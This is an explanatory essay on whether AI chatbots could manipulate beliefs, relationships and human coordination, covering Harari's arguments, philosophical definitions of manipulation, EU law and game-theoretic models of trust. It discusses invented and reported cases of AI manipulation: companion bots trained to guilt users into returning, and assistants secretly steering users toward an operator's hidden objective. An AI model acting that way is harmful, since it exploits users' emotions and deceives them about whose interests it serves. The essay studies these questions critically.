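# Manipulation of Language, Relationships and Human Coordination by AI

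## The claim and where it came from

People cooperate with strangers largely through words. They sign contracts, obey laws, arrive at a meeting at the time given in an email, and accept election results because they expect nearly everyone else to accept them. This is called coordination, which means that people choose actions that fit together because each expects the others to do their part. It depends on a shared language, some trust in what others say, and the relationships in which that trust develops.

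Software that produces fluent language now has a part in all three. Several writers, the historian Yuval Noah Harari the best known among them, have argued that it could leave people less able to coordinate. They seldom lay the argument out in full. Stripped down, it has four steps:

1. An AI system can change what a person believes, or change the message that one person sends to another.
2. It does so in ordinary use, for very large numbers of people.
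3. The changes add up, either because they push many people in the same direction or because they give people reason to trust one another's words less.
4. People then coordinate worse than they otherwise would.

Any of these can be true without the next one being true. A chatbot may persuade paid volunteers but have no effect on people who are free to close the chat. It may change the opinions of a million people, half in one direction and half in the other, and leave the average opinion unchanged. A population may also come to think more alike without coordinating any worse, since people who share a view often find it easier to act together. Strong evidence that chatbots persuade people is therefore not enough to conclude that they damage coordination.

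### The software and the incentive

Most of these programs are large language models (LLMs), the basis of today's chatbots. To build one, a developer collects an enormous amount of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program guesses the next token in a passage, and an algorithm measures the error and slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce it. This is repeated a very large number of times. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) describes the result as a model of the statistical patterns in sequences of tokens. Developers then train the model further to converse naturally and carry out tasks. At that stage a company decides which replies count as good, and if it bases that decision partly on users' approval or return visits, training will favour replies that produce them.

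Engagement usually means measured use of a product, such as clicks, time spent, replies and return visits. A company has an attention incentive when its revenue, or the reward it uses in training, grows with engagement. Engagement is a poor guide to benefit, since someone may open an app every evening because it helps, because it soothes, or because they cannot stop, and the number of visits is the same in each case.

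### From scarce attention to engagement

The oldest part of the argument is about attention. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, began a 1971 essay on information-rich organisations with his neighbours' pet rabbits, which multiply until lettuce is scarce. Information similarly consumes its recipients' attention, Simon reasoned, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints the passage and some less familiar ones. Simon thought that the recipient bears most of the cost of information, and told friends to work out what their newspaper cost them, including the hours spent reading it. His rule for designers was that a new information system reduces the demands on everyone else's attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out.

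Simon was not alarmed. He believed that people at all levels of intelligence have enough common sense to protect them from the worst of what reaches them, and he quoted his father's advice never to sign in the presence of a salesman. With a day to think, most people find the flaw in a fast talker's argument. The later critics of AI disagree with him on this point. His father's rule works only if the salesman eventually leaves, and a chatbot on a phone is available at any hour.

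Advertising turned scarce attention into something companies could sell. Platforms such as Facebook and YouTube rank content to promote engagement because that raises advertising revenue. *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a Philosophy Now review of the historian's book on information networks, says that in practice angry nonsense then crowds out moderate discussion. Tristan Harris, a founder of the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology, calls social media humanity's "first contact with AI". *Tristan Harris on the AI Dilemma* (Carrigan, 2023) reports his argument that maximising engagement looked like an innocuous aim and caused harm as a side effect. The essays that follow mostly assume that engagement ranking divides people, though that is a question for experiments.

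### Language as an operating system

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable LLM. Ten days later the *New York Times* published an essay by Harari, Harris and Aza Raskin, also a founder of the Center. *AI Devouring Human Culture* (Berkowitz, 2023) quotes its central passage. The three wrote that "language is the operating system of human culture" and that law, money, gods, nations, friendships and computer code come from it. An operating system is the software on which all other programs run, so anyone who can alter it can alter whatever runs on top. They therefore feared that an AI with a mastery of language could "hack and manipulate the operating system of civilization". They imagined a system that could exploit the weaknesses and addictions of the human mind while forming intimate relationships with people. They noted that no human can hope to beat a computer at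 chess, and asked what would happen once the same was true of politics or religion.

*A.I. is ‘seizing the master key of civilization’* (Mollman, 2023) reports that the political half of the essay treated the ranking of social media feeds as humanity's first encounter with AI, which it had lost, and LLMs as the second. As proof of the loss, the three said that Americans could no longer agree on who had won elections. They asked governments to gain time and modernise their institutions before daily life came to depend on AI, but proposed no particular law.

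Elections are a better example than they may seem. People disagree about most things and still coordinate well; drivers with opposite politics keep to the same side of the road. A dispute over who won an election is different, because people rely on the announced result to know whom to obey. As an argument about AI, though, the essay relies heavily on its metaphor. Law and money do depend on language, but law also depends on courts and police, and money on banks and tax offices. Their dependence on language therefore doesn't establish how easily a new source of words can change what people do with them.

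A month later, Harari went further on his own in *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, which *The Economist* published on 28 April 2023. He made an argument about online political debate that does not depend on the metaphor. A person who argues with a bot, believing it is human, wastes the effort because the bot has no opinion to change, but the bot can refine its messages until they persuade the person.

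The essay's best-known idea is that "the battlefront is shifting from attention to intimacy". A feed can hold people's attention, but people change their minds for those they are close to, and software can now simulate closeness with millions of people at once. Harari's example was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who publicly declared in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and lost his job over it. Harari asked what else chatbots could lead people to do if one could lead someone to risk a career. One engineer with unusual convictions is weak evidence for a claim about millions of people, and Harari presented the case as a question. He also predicted that people would rely on a single AI adviser in place of search engines and newspapers. The first regulation he proposed was a modest requirement that AI systems disclose that they are AI.

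Harari has since made the link to coordination more explicit. At Davos in January 2026, he said that humans took over the world because they discovered how to use words to get huge numbers of strangers to cooperate. Building an army, for instance, means convincing thousands of people who have never met. He called this ability "our superpower" and said that AI was about to take it away, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) records him remarking in London that October that people have the most sophisticated information technology in history and "can no longer agree". He gave no measurements in either talk. He offered a mechanism and a prediction, and the prediction could be wrong even if the mechanism is real.

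### The attachment economy

The Center for Humane Technology calls the move from attention to intimacy the "attachment economy." Its *Welcome to the Attachment Economy* (January 2026) argued that social media companies had turned people's focus into a commodity and that chatbot companies were now doing the same with people's capacity to bond. The idea comes from Zak Stein, a researcher who founded a coalition to study psychological harm from AI. The Center's *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We're Not Ready* explains his reasoning at more length. In psychology, attachment is the system by which infants bond with their caregivers, and those early bonds become a template for later ones. Stein worries less about headline cases, such as users who lose touch with reality, than about the many people who would never receive a diagnosis but come to prefer confiding in a machine.

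Stein answers the objection that children have always had teddy bears by noting that a teddy bear does not simulate emotion or adapt its personality to keep a child's interest, and that a healthy child who has to choose between the bear and their mother picks the mother. Stein concludes that an AI tutor should teach mathematics without giving life advice, be duller than people, and prompt a teacher or parent to give the praise.

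This is advocacy, and its evidence consists of dozens of cases, analysed by Stein, in which something went badly wrong. Such cases can show that a harm occurs and what it is like to experience, but not how common it is or how many of the same people would have fallen ill anyway. A therapist who commented on the Center's article thought the causation ran largely the other way, because communities had already thinned out and companion chatbots then found a market among people who had lost them. Heavy users would be lonely under either account, so a survey that finds loneliness among them cannot establish which is right.

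### Is AI an agent or an institution?

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) argues that it is a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi develop this argument in *AI as Social Technology*, where they class LLMs with libraries and languages, and also with markets and bureaucracies. They think Harari starts from a mistake when he insists that AI systems are agents, not tools, because they can make decisions by themselves. In their view, a person who chats with an LLM is in a relationship with the many authors whose text went into it, and the machinery between them creates the illusion of a single partner.

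They cite a 2018 work by Harari for the claim that AI strengthens dictators by making manipulation possible at scale, and reply that nobody knows whether this is true. They point out that repressive states suppress the behaviour that would give a program the data to predict unrest. They also criticise the whole genre for moving from a simplified picture of technology to a simplified picture of society without examining the messy ways the two interact.

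This is a good criticism of talk about an alien intelligence with designs on civilisation. It is a much weaker criticism of the four steps, because none of them needs an AI with purposes of its own. Markets have no intentions either, yet Farrell and Shalizi themselves write that markets and bureaucracies have devoured older and more intimate forms of social life. Their view shifts attention to the companies that choose the training rewards, the people who deploy the systems, and who gains or loses as a result.

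A more practical doubt goes back to Simon. In the comments on an Econlib reply to Harari's essay, one reader objected that "attention is scarce, not text". There was already plenty of political content, the reader argued, so people had little reason to read what bots added. Another reader pointed to "wrong number" text-message scams, in which swindlers chat with a victim for weeks before asking for money. The need for human labour limits these scams, and chatbots could remove that limit. Scarce attention is a strong objection to the idea of flooding the internet with propaganda, but a weaker one to concerns about chatbots that people choose to open for advice or company.

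### Persuasion, mediation and replacement

The writers above tend to run together three ways in which AI might affect coordination. They involve different mechanisms and call for different evidence.

**Persuasion** is any communication meant to change what someone believes or does, whether by fair or unfair means. Here, an AI system talks to a person and changes their opinion. This may be good, as when a chatbot uses accurate facts to talk someone out of a false belief. Manipulation is a narrower and more worrying kind of persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning. Coordination is at risk if a few systems push whole populations in one direction, or if they tell each person a different story.

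In **mediation**, people still communicate with each other, but an AI system writes, edits, summarises or explains the messages. This can matter even if no one's opinion changes. Readers learn something from a long apology partly because it took effort to write (economists would call it a costly signal), and they learn less if a program could have produced it in seconds. Mediation also has benefits, for instance for someone writing in a second language. Farrell and Shalizi suggest that an LLM could also answer officials' questions about how a general strategy applies to their own case, including cases that its drafters never thought of. They add that it might give very different answers to people who word the question differently. That would undo part of the benefit, because a shared text helps people coordinate only to the extent that they interpret it the same way.

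**Replacement** is the route Stein worries about. Time a person might have spent with other people goes to an AI companion, a chatbot for friendship, romance or emotional support. Even if everything the companion says is true and kind, the person may end up with fewer people to rely on. The companion may instead fill hours that would have been empty, or give a shy person practice at conversation. The attention incentive is easiest to see here, because a company that earns by the hour or by monthly subscription gains when users come back.

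### How to read the experiments

Suppose researchers randomly split 1,000 adults into two groups. One group talks for ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for a new tram line. The other, the control group, talks with the same chatbot about cooking. Everyone then rates the tram line from 0 to 100. Because the split was random, any earlier differences between the groups, such as in politics, age or loneliness, should be due to chance. If their ratings differ by more than chance would produce, the conversation about the tram caused the difference. This makes a randomised experiment stronger evidence than a survey, in which people have chosen for themselves how much to use a chatbot.

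Suppose the control group's average rating is 44 and the other group's is 49. If a rating above 50 counts as support, about 40% of the control group and about 48% of the other group support the tram line. The difference is 8 percentage points, which is one fifth of the control group's 40%, so "support rose by 8 points" and "support rose by 20 percent" can describe the same result.

Studies use different scales, so researchers compare them by dividing the difference in averages by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how spread out the answers are. If the SD of the ratings is 25, the five-point gap is 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2 SD. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who heard the case for the tram gives a higher rating than about 58% of the control group, compared with 50% if the case had no effect. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect and 0.8 a large one. These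 labels are rough, and a small effect on a close vote can matter more than a large effect on a matter of taste.

Chance makes any such figure uncertain. With 500 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval, the usual range of plausible values, runs from about 2 to 14 points. With 50 in each group, it would run from roughly 11 points against the tram to 27 in favour, so the same 8 points would be compatible with no effect. A small study that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

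Even the larger trial measured the effect of only one conversation, a few minutes after it ended, on people who had agreed to have it. It does not show whether the change lasts or whether anyone would have sought out the conversation. The effect on a whole country also depends on whether chatbots argue for the same side. A one-point shift among 100 million voters is a million people if every chatbot argues for the same side, but the net shift is close to zero if half of them argue for the other.

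## What counts as manipulation when no one intends it

An experiment like the one about the tram line can show that a chatbot changed people's minds, but not whether it manipulated them, because the ratings are the same whether people heard a good argument or gave in to a bad one. Telling the two apart requires a definition of manipulation, and philosophers wrote most existing definitions with a human manipulator in mind. A scheming colleague knows what they are doing, but a chatbot may flatter or alarm its users because of how a company trained it, without anyone at the company having chosen the words.

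Four invented cases put the definitions under strain:

- A campaign bot tells voters only true things about a candidate's tax plan and leaves out every fact that counts against it.
- A companion chatbot tells a user who is signing off that it will miss them. Nobody wrote the line. Training made it more common because such replies kept earlier users coming back.
- An editor built into a social network makes every post slightly more confident, so that "I think" becomes "clearly".
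- An assistant that people use for everyday questions has a secret instruction from its operator to favour a particular housing policy.

### Persuasion and its neighbours

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) describes rational persuasion as influence through honest and rational arguments, which leaves people with beliefs they authentically endorse. It describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. The report adds that researchers disagree about how to distinguish the two in practice.

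*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from a Google DeepMind team, focuses on reasoning instead of awareness. It counts bypassing or weakening someone's reasoning as manipulation only if it is deliberate, for instance when the manipulator exploits a known bias or misrepresents the facts. Deception is the special case in which the manipulator deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion forcibly restricts what a person can choose but can leave their reasoning intact, as when someone hands over a wallet at gunpoint. Nudging changes how the options are arranged, as when a cafeteria manager puts the fruit at eye level.

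The same team distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Process harm lies in the attempt to subvert someone's reasoning, and by their definition manipulation always involves it. Outcome harm occurs only if the person is persuaded and the resulting belief or action is bad for them. A chatbot that frightens someone into buying a pension that turns out to suit them causes process harm but no outcome harm. An honest argument that persuades someone to make an investment that later fails causes only outcome harm.

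The two kinds of harm also need different measurements. Akbulut and colleagues use the number of manipulative cues in the chatbot's messages as a proxy for process harm, and changes in people's beliefs and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. They call the second measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy because honest arguments change beliefs too. In their experiments, the number of cues did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed.

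In both definitions the manipulator has a purpose, acting to achieve a goal in one and deliberately in the other. Yet Bengio and colleagues also discuss "unintended manipulative effects", such as psychological dependence on products that developers optimised for engagement. Their definition, read strictly, would exclude many of these effects. Either unintended manipulation is a contradiction, or purpose has to mean something looser than a person's plan.

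### Three accounts, four cases

The best-known philosophical account in work on technology is Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum's view that manipulation is hidden influence. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes their explanation that the target is not conscious of the influence and "couldn't easily become aware of" it. This explains why people feel like puppets when they find out they were manipulated. Someone who sees an influence can weigh, discount or resist it.

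Some manipulation happens in plain view, which is a problem for the account that defines manipulation as hidden influence. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. A father who thinks New York is dangerous spends a weekend telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she cancels the trip. She may know exactly what he is doing. Defenders of the account can reply that she weighed his plea like any other consideration, so the choice was hers. Klenk's deeper objection is that if manipulation must be hidden, an act stops being manipulation when the target notices it, even though the manipulator did nothing different. That shifts responsibility onto the target and encourages governments to educate the public when they should be regulating manipulators.

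Robert Noggle's account focuses on the target's mind. In a 1996 paper he argued that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals they should meet, and that a manipulator tries to make them fall short. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. The father's guilt trip fits this account if the guilt is excessive. Nagging and peer pressure fit less well, because they need not cause a false belief or a misplaced feeling. In 2025 Noggle widened the account to cover them. He argued that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, and that giving in to pressure against one's better judgement is also a mistake.

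Philosophers who favour this approach disagree about whose standard applies. Noggle's 1996 version depends on whether the manipulator regards the belief or emotion as faulty, while others depend on whether it is actually faulty. Both versions usually give the same result when one person influences another, but a training algorithm has no opinion about which emotions suit a situation, so only the second version can apply to it.

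Klenk's own proposal is that manipulation is careless influence. A person acts manipulatively when they meet two conditions:

1. They aim for someone to do, think or feel something, and use some method to bring it about.
2. They disregard whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A car dealer who appeals to a buyer's pride may sincerely believe that the buyer needs the car. On Klenk's account, the dealer is still manipulative if they would have used the same line whether or not it helped the buyer see why they need it. Klenk allows that manipulation can be open and doesn't assume that it is always wrong. He accepts that parents of small children manipulate them constantly, and suspects that they are often right to.

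Applied to the four cases, the accounts give these answers:

| Case | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state | Careless influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign bot | No, if voters know who runs it and expect one side | Yes, if the true facts add up to a false picture | Depends on how the campaign chose the facts |
| Companion | In part: the plea is open, the reason for it is not | Yes, if the guilt is misplaced, but nobody attempted it | Yes, on the company's part |
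| Editor | Hidden from readers, but by nobody's design | Readers overrate the writer's certainty, but nobody attempted it | No, since nobody is aiming at the readers |
| Assistant | Yes | Yes, about whether the advice is impartial | No, if the operator insists on sound reasons |

The campaign bot divides them because true statements can mislead. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane and tells them about real, recent crashes. A campaign that picks the facts it considers most important is giving voters reasons, even if the selection is partial. If it instead tests a thousand true statements and keeps the ones that move voters most, it is not concerned with reasons, though voters might see the same ten sentences either way. Akbulut and colleagues had to deal with this problem when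 designing their study. Their control group read information cards instead of talking to the chatbot, but the cards were also one-sided, so one-sided selection is the baseline in their comparison.

Klenk's account can clear the secretly instructed assistant of manipulation, even though somebody plainly intends the influence. An operator who hides the instruction but allows only accurate, relevant arguments is not careless in Klenk's sense. Most people would still feel cheated on finding out, which suggests that secrecy is a wrong in itself. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation by an AI system as covertly steering a user toward an objective hidden from that user. In the paper's study of 488 people who took advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective, those who saw live warnings shifted 78% less toward that objective. The warnings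 covered the chatbot's tactics as well as its hidden incentives, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of revealing the objective.

Some philosophers conclude from disagreements like these that no definition will fit every case. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats manipulation as a cluster of features that an influence can have to a greater or lesser degree. Barnhill suggests that, for practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than finding the feature that prompts the accusation and asking whether it is objectionable. This is sensible advice for software, which often has some of these features without the others.

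### Incentive without a plan

Carroll and colleagues set aside cases where people use AI to manipulate others, and ask how a system might come to manipulate people when its designers don't intend it. They examine incentive, intent, covertness and harm, and find problems with including any of them in a definition of manipulation.

A behaviour is incentivised when it increases a system's reward in training. Suppose the companion's developer rewards replies after which the user returns the next day. After "good night", 60 users in every 100 return, and after "I'll miss you", 66 do. The algorithm makes the reply that earned more reward slightly more likely, and over many rounds "I'll miss you" becomes the usual farewell. Return visits, like other measures of engagement, don't show whether the six extra users in every 100 felt welcome or guilty.

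Researchers draw such situations as causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. Here an arrow runs from the reply to the user's feelings, another from the feelings to the return visit, and a third from the visit to the reward. Because a path from the reply to the reward passes through the user's feelings, the system has an incentive to influence them. A system that optimises over a longer period has more opportunity to do so. No single recommendation can make someone addicted, but a capable system that optimises over months could lead a person to addiction in small steps.

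An incentive to manipulate does not guarantee that a system will do so, since training may be too short or the data too limited for the system to learn it. Language models can also manipulate without an incentive, by imitating the many examples in the novels and internet arguments they learn from.

Intent is harder to define. Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about whether the system has a mind, and they say that the definition does not reduce its designers' responsibility. One possible test, which they take from work by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, is to change the consequences of an action and see whether the behaviour adapts. If sad farewells began to drive users away and the companion switched to whatever kept them, that would suggest something like an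 aim, whereas continuing to say that it would miss people would look more like a habit.

A definition that requires intent therefore depends on something nobody can yet measure reliably. A definition without that requirement covers too much, including a harmful message that a system tries once at random during training and never repeats. The companion's line is an intermediate case, because it is systematic and rewarded but need not involve any planning. Klenk's account handles this case best when applied to the company rather than the chatbot's inner workings. The company aims to bring people back, and it chose to train on return visits, a method that doesn't account for whether people have good reason to return. On that view, the company acted manipulatively even though no one thought of the line.

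Covertness comes in degrees. A user may know that they are talking to software, and even that the company wants them back, without knowing that a particular sentence appears because it worked on other users. Judging harm requires comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened. Without the companion, its user might have gone to bed on time or might have sat up alone. Carroll and colleagues note that comparing people with how they were before does not solve this problem, because people change anyway and many changes are good for them. Some researchers avoid the judgement by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Under that definition, a program that orders mathematics exercises to help pupils learn faster would be manipulative, even if the pupils had asked for it.

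### When the harm is shared

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) describes a person who stays on a platform longer than they want to and doesn't get the laundry done. The loss is trivial on any one evening, but such evenings can add up to years of mindless scrolling. If ten million people lose an evening each, the total is large, but it is still the sum of individual losses, and anyone who put the phone down would get their own evening back. Harm to coordination can be different, because what is lost may be people's ability to rely on one another.

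Klenk retells a wartime example of this from the philosophers Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville. Japanese propagandists promised good treatment to any African American soldier who defected. The Black soldiers knew that the promise was false, and the Japanese knew that they knew. But white soldiers could not be sure of this, or could not be sure that their comrades were sure. It was no longer common knowledge that everyone would stay and fight, and the army withdrew the Black units. The example would need better support as history, but it works as an argument because the promise could do its damage without any soldier believing it, so a test that measured each soldier's belief in the promise would have found no effect.

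The editor could do something similar without a propagandist. Suppose that equal numbers of posts contained "clearly" and "I think", and that those with "clearly" proved right 90% of the time and those with "I think" 60% of the time. If the editor changes every "I think" to "clearly", posts with "clearly" are now right 75% of the time. Readers who learn this no longer overrate what they read and need not hold any false belief, but they can no longer tell the stronger posts from the weaker ones. Even a careful writer who never uses the editor can no longer use "clearly" to set her best-supported claims apart.

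If the editor made every phrase one step more confident and kept the steps distinct, readers could learn to adjust and nobody would lose anything. Languages change this way all the time. Harm arises when the editor gives different degrees of confidence the same wording, or when only some writers use it and readers can't tell which.

Such a drift is hard to call manipulation if nobody steers it, because nobody is targeting readers, trying to mislead them or deliberately hiding anything from them. It is more like pollution, in that each edit helps the writer who wanted it, while the harm falls on everyone who reads. The distinction affects the remedy, because people who learn of a secret instruction can discount the advice, whereas a label saying that AI edited a post would not tell them whether the writer originally wrote "clearly" or "I think".

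Drift can become manipulation if someone learns of it and keeps it for their own ends, for example because confident posts attract more replies. The company might say that any editor has to adopt some tone. Defenders of nudging make the same point about cafeterias, where something has to go at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia responds that people on a packed underground train can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't excuse a man who uses the bumping as cover to shove a rival for a job out of the closing doors.

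### The threshold in European law

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans subliminal techniques, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, but, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, only where the practice causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The word "purposefully" seems to rule out unintended manipulation, but the article also refers to techniques with either the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour.

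Lawyers have ways to address manipulation that no person planned. *Manipulation and the AI Act* suggests inferring an AI system's intention from that of its designers or users, from the product's purpose, or from its foreseeable effects, much as negligence law does. Once the companion's developer has data showing that sad farewells bring people back, that effect is foreseeable. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, written while the Act was still a draft, proposed interpreting "purposefully" in terms of incentive, intent and covertness, and warned that requiring covertness too strictly would exclude guilt trips. Financial law varies by country on whether intent is needed at all. Carroll and colleagues report that market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

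The harm threshold is the bigger obstacle. A late night with an AI companion or a slightly overrated post is not significant harm by any ordinary reading. Harm that builds up in one person over years might qualify, but its cause would be difficult to prove. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately set a lower threshold in their evaluation because seriously harming volunteers would be unethical, they wanted to detect several kinds of harm, and small individual harms may add up to a large one across a society. Developers can also look for manipulative cues before release, when there are no outcomes to measure yet.

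Banning manipulative processes whether or not they cause harm would also have drawbacks. Carroll and colleagues note that one broad definition of manipulation could cover a story that plays on its readers' emotions. Cohen argues that much everyday manipulation reduces awkwardness and helps people get along, as when someone puts an insecure guest at ease. It therefore seems reasonable to look for manipulative processes in testing and to require serious harm before imposing a legal penalty. But neither approach would cover the editor, because its edits may contain no manipulative cue and no single reader suffers significant harm.

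## Formal models of coordination, signals and edited opinion

The editor that turned "I think" into "clearly" does hardly any harm to any one reader. Researchers can use formal models to examine whether such small changes can still make people worse at coordinating. The modeller specifies what each person wants, knows and expects of the others, then calculates what everyone will do. This can establish that a mechanism is possible and what it depends on, but not how often it operates, because the modeller picks the numbers.

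### Conventions and common knowledge

American drivers keep to the right because other drivers do, and the left would serve just as well. The philosopher David Lewis analysed cases like this in his 1969 book *Convention*, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as arguably still the received view. Lewis began with coordination problems, in which people want their actions to fit together and more than one arrangement would do. A convention is a regular pattern of behaviour that solves such a problem each time it comes up. His full definition, which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) reprints, requires several things to be true and to be common knowledge in the group:

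- Everyone follows the pattern and expects everyone else to follow it.
- Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
- Everyone prefers that all follow the pattern, provided that nearly all do.
- There is some other pattern that everyone would have preferred to follow if nearly all had followed that one instead.

The last condition makes conventions arbitrary. Lewis thought that language works this way too.

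A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without limit. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, every student arrives in class knowing that the teacher will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. When one of them says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, even though nobody has learned anything new about the teacher. What people know about each other's knowledge matters whenever they have to guess each other's moves. Two people who lose each other in a department store will each go where they expect the other to go, which depends on where the other expects them to go, and so on.

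Nobody can hold an infinite series of thoughts about other people's thoughts. Lewis argued that people need only have reason to believe each further step if they came to consider it, and that a public event gives them reason to believe every step at once. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, tested whether people treat public events this way. Participants read stories such as one about two neighbours and a car crash. In one version the neighbours watched the crash together, and in another only one saw it, while the other was told privately about the crash and that the neighbour had seen it. Participants agreed that the characters could justifiably hold beliefs about each other's beliefs to any depth 63% of the time when the crash was seen together and 23% of the time in the private version. This suggests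 that people treat public events as special, but that some also see common knowledge where there is none.

The political scientist Michael Chwe used common knowledge to explain customs that otherwise look wasteful. Chwe (1998), in *Culture, Circles, and Commercials*, argues that a mass ceremony helps to constitute power because it generates common knowledge, whatever its content. Talking in an inward-facing circle helps people coordinate for a similar reason, as does advertising on popular, expensive television shows, which suits products that people want partly because others will have them. In *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge*, Chwe also describes a radio soap opera that had an effect, apparently only when villagers heard it over a loudspeaker or at community meetings.

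### How much trust a promise needs

Suppose Ana and Ben could rent a market stall together on Saturday. If both turn up, each earns 4. If only one does, that person earns 0. Either can work an ordinary shift instead and earn 3 whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone.

Ben promises to come. If Ana believes him with probability *p*, she can expect 4*p* from the stall and 3 from her shift, so she should join only if *p* is at least 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. When promises like Ben's have a credibility of 0.9, the stall is worth 3.6 to her and she goes. If their credibility falls to 0.7, the stall is worth 2.8 and she takes the shift. Ben reasons the same way about her promise. Both then get 3 instead of 4, even though their preferences haven't changed.

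An editing tool could cause that fall without inventing anything. Suppose 100 people write "I'll be there" and 90 of them are sincere, meaning they will come if they expect the other person to. Many others write "I'll try". A tool that makes messages more definite changes 29 of those, all from people who don't intend to come, to "I'll be there". Now 90 of the 129 promises are sincere, or about 0.7. The sincere people haven't changed, but they can foresee that their promises will no longer persuade anyone, so they stay away too. The share of promises that people keep can then drop well below 0.7.

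The loss depends on whether trust falls below the threshold. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 wouldn't affect Ana and Ben's cooperation, so an experiment might find a decline in trust but not in cooperation. A fall from 0.76 to 0.74 would end the arrangement. If the shift paid only 1, the threshold would be 0.25 and Ana would still go at 0.7. AI can also help cooperation by making people more reliable. At the original threshold, a scheduling assistant that raised credibility from 0.7 to 0.8 would start cooperation.

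Kyle Thomas, Steven Pinker and colleagues ran a similar game with real payments in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*. Online participants played butchers and bakers, who could work alone for a guaranteed profit or combine hot dogs and buns for a larger one if both chose to. The researchers varied how players learned that combining would pay more. About 15% of players tried to cooperate when they knew this but didn't know whether their partner did, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015). About 50% tried when they knew that their partner also knew, and 85% tried when a loudspeaker announced it to both. When players didn't know what their partner knew, the figure stayed at about 15% even if the researchers changed the payouts or the number of people involved.

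### Why private messages fall short

A chatbot talks to one person at a time and may choose different words for each, whereas a loudspeaker gives everyone the same words at the same moment. Suppose an assistant separately tells Ana and Ben that the stall is available, using the arguments most likely to appeal to each. Both now know about the stall, but Ana doesn't know what Ben read. If the assistant tells her that Ben also knows about the stall, she still doesn't know whether he has been told that she knows. A further message can tell her that he has, but it may leave her unsure whether he knows that she was told about him.

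Adding more of these layers never produces common knowledge. De Freitas and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of two generals who will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone. A messenger can carry the plan, a confirmation, and a confirmation of the confirmation, but whichever general sent the last message can't be sure it arrived. If Ana and Ben stand side by side and read a notice on the market's board, what it says becomes common knowledge between them at once.

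In practice, people can coordinate without full common knowledge. Half of Thomas's players cooperated without an announcement, and people made plans by letter and telephone long before chatbots existed. *Beyond unison*, an article on making music together, summarises formal work on "common *p*-belief", where everyone believes something with probability at least *p*, believes with at least that probability that everyone else does, and so on. When *p* is close to 1, people behave approximately as they would under full common knowledge.

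Tailored messages do harm mainly when they replace public ones. A personal reminder does no harm if people still read the public notice. But if everyone stops reading the board because an assistant summarises it for them, they no longer know that others have read the same thing, and the more they know about the tailoring, the more reason they have to doubt that others have. Someone who doesn't know about the tailoring may wrongly act as though a private message had been public. An assistant could avoid most of these problems by showing everyone the same statement of the time and place and adapting only the explanation around it.

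### Costly signals and cheap letters

Ben gave up nothing by writing his promise. Economists call such messages cheap talk, which can still work when people want the same outcome. If Ben means to work his shift, he earns 3 whatever Ana does, so he gains nothing by misleading her. When people's interests conflict, they have reason to exaggerate, and giving them more information can make this worse.

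*Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) models two employees who exchange reports through an AI assistant. Each employee knows local conditions and privately prefers a stronger or weaker response than the firm wants, while the assistant has an overall forecast for the project. If the assistant reveals a high enough forecast before they report, an employee with moderate preferences gains by claiming stronger ones, because the claim pulls the colleague's decision in the direction the employee wants. When coordination matters only a little, the firm can therefore do better with an assistant that keeps the forecast vague. The best policy for the firm can leave both employees worse off than if they had talked directly to each other. An assistant that only forwards their reports makes no difference in the model, and a human go-between with the same information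 could do everything the AI does, since the results depend on which information the go-between releases, when, and in whose interest.

When people have reason to exaggerate, a reader can look for a costly signal instead of relying on their claims. The economist Michael Spence set out this idea in a 1973 paper on hiring. A signal is informative if sending it costs more for people it would misrepresent.

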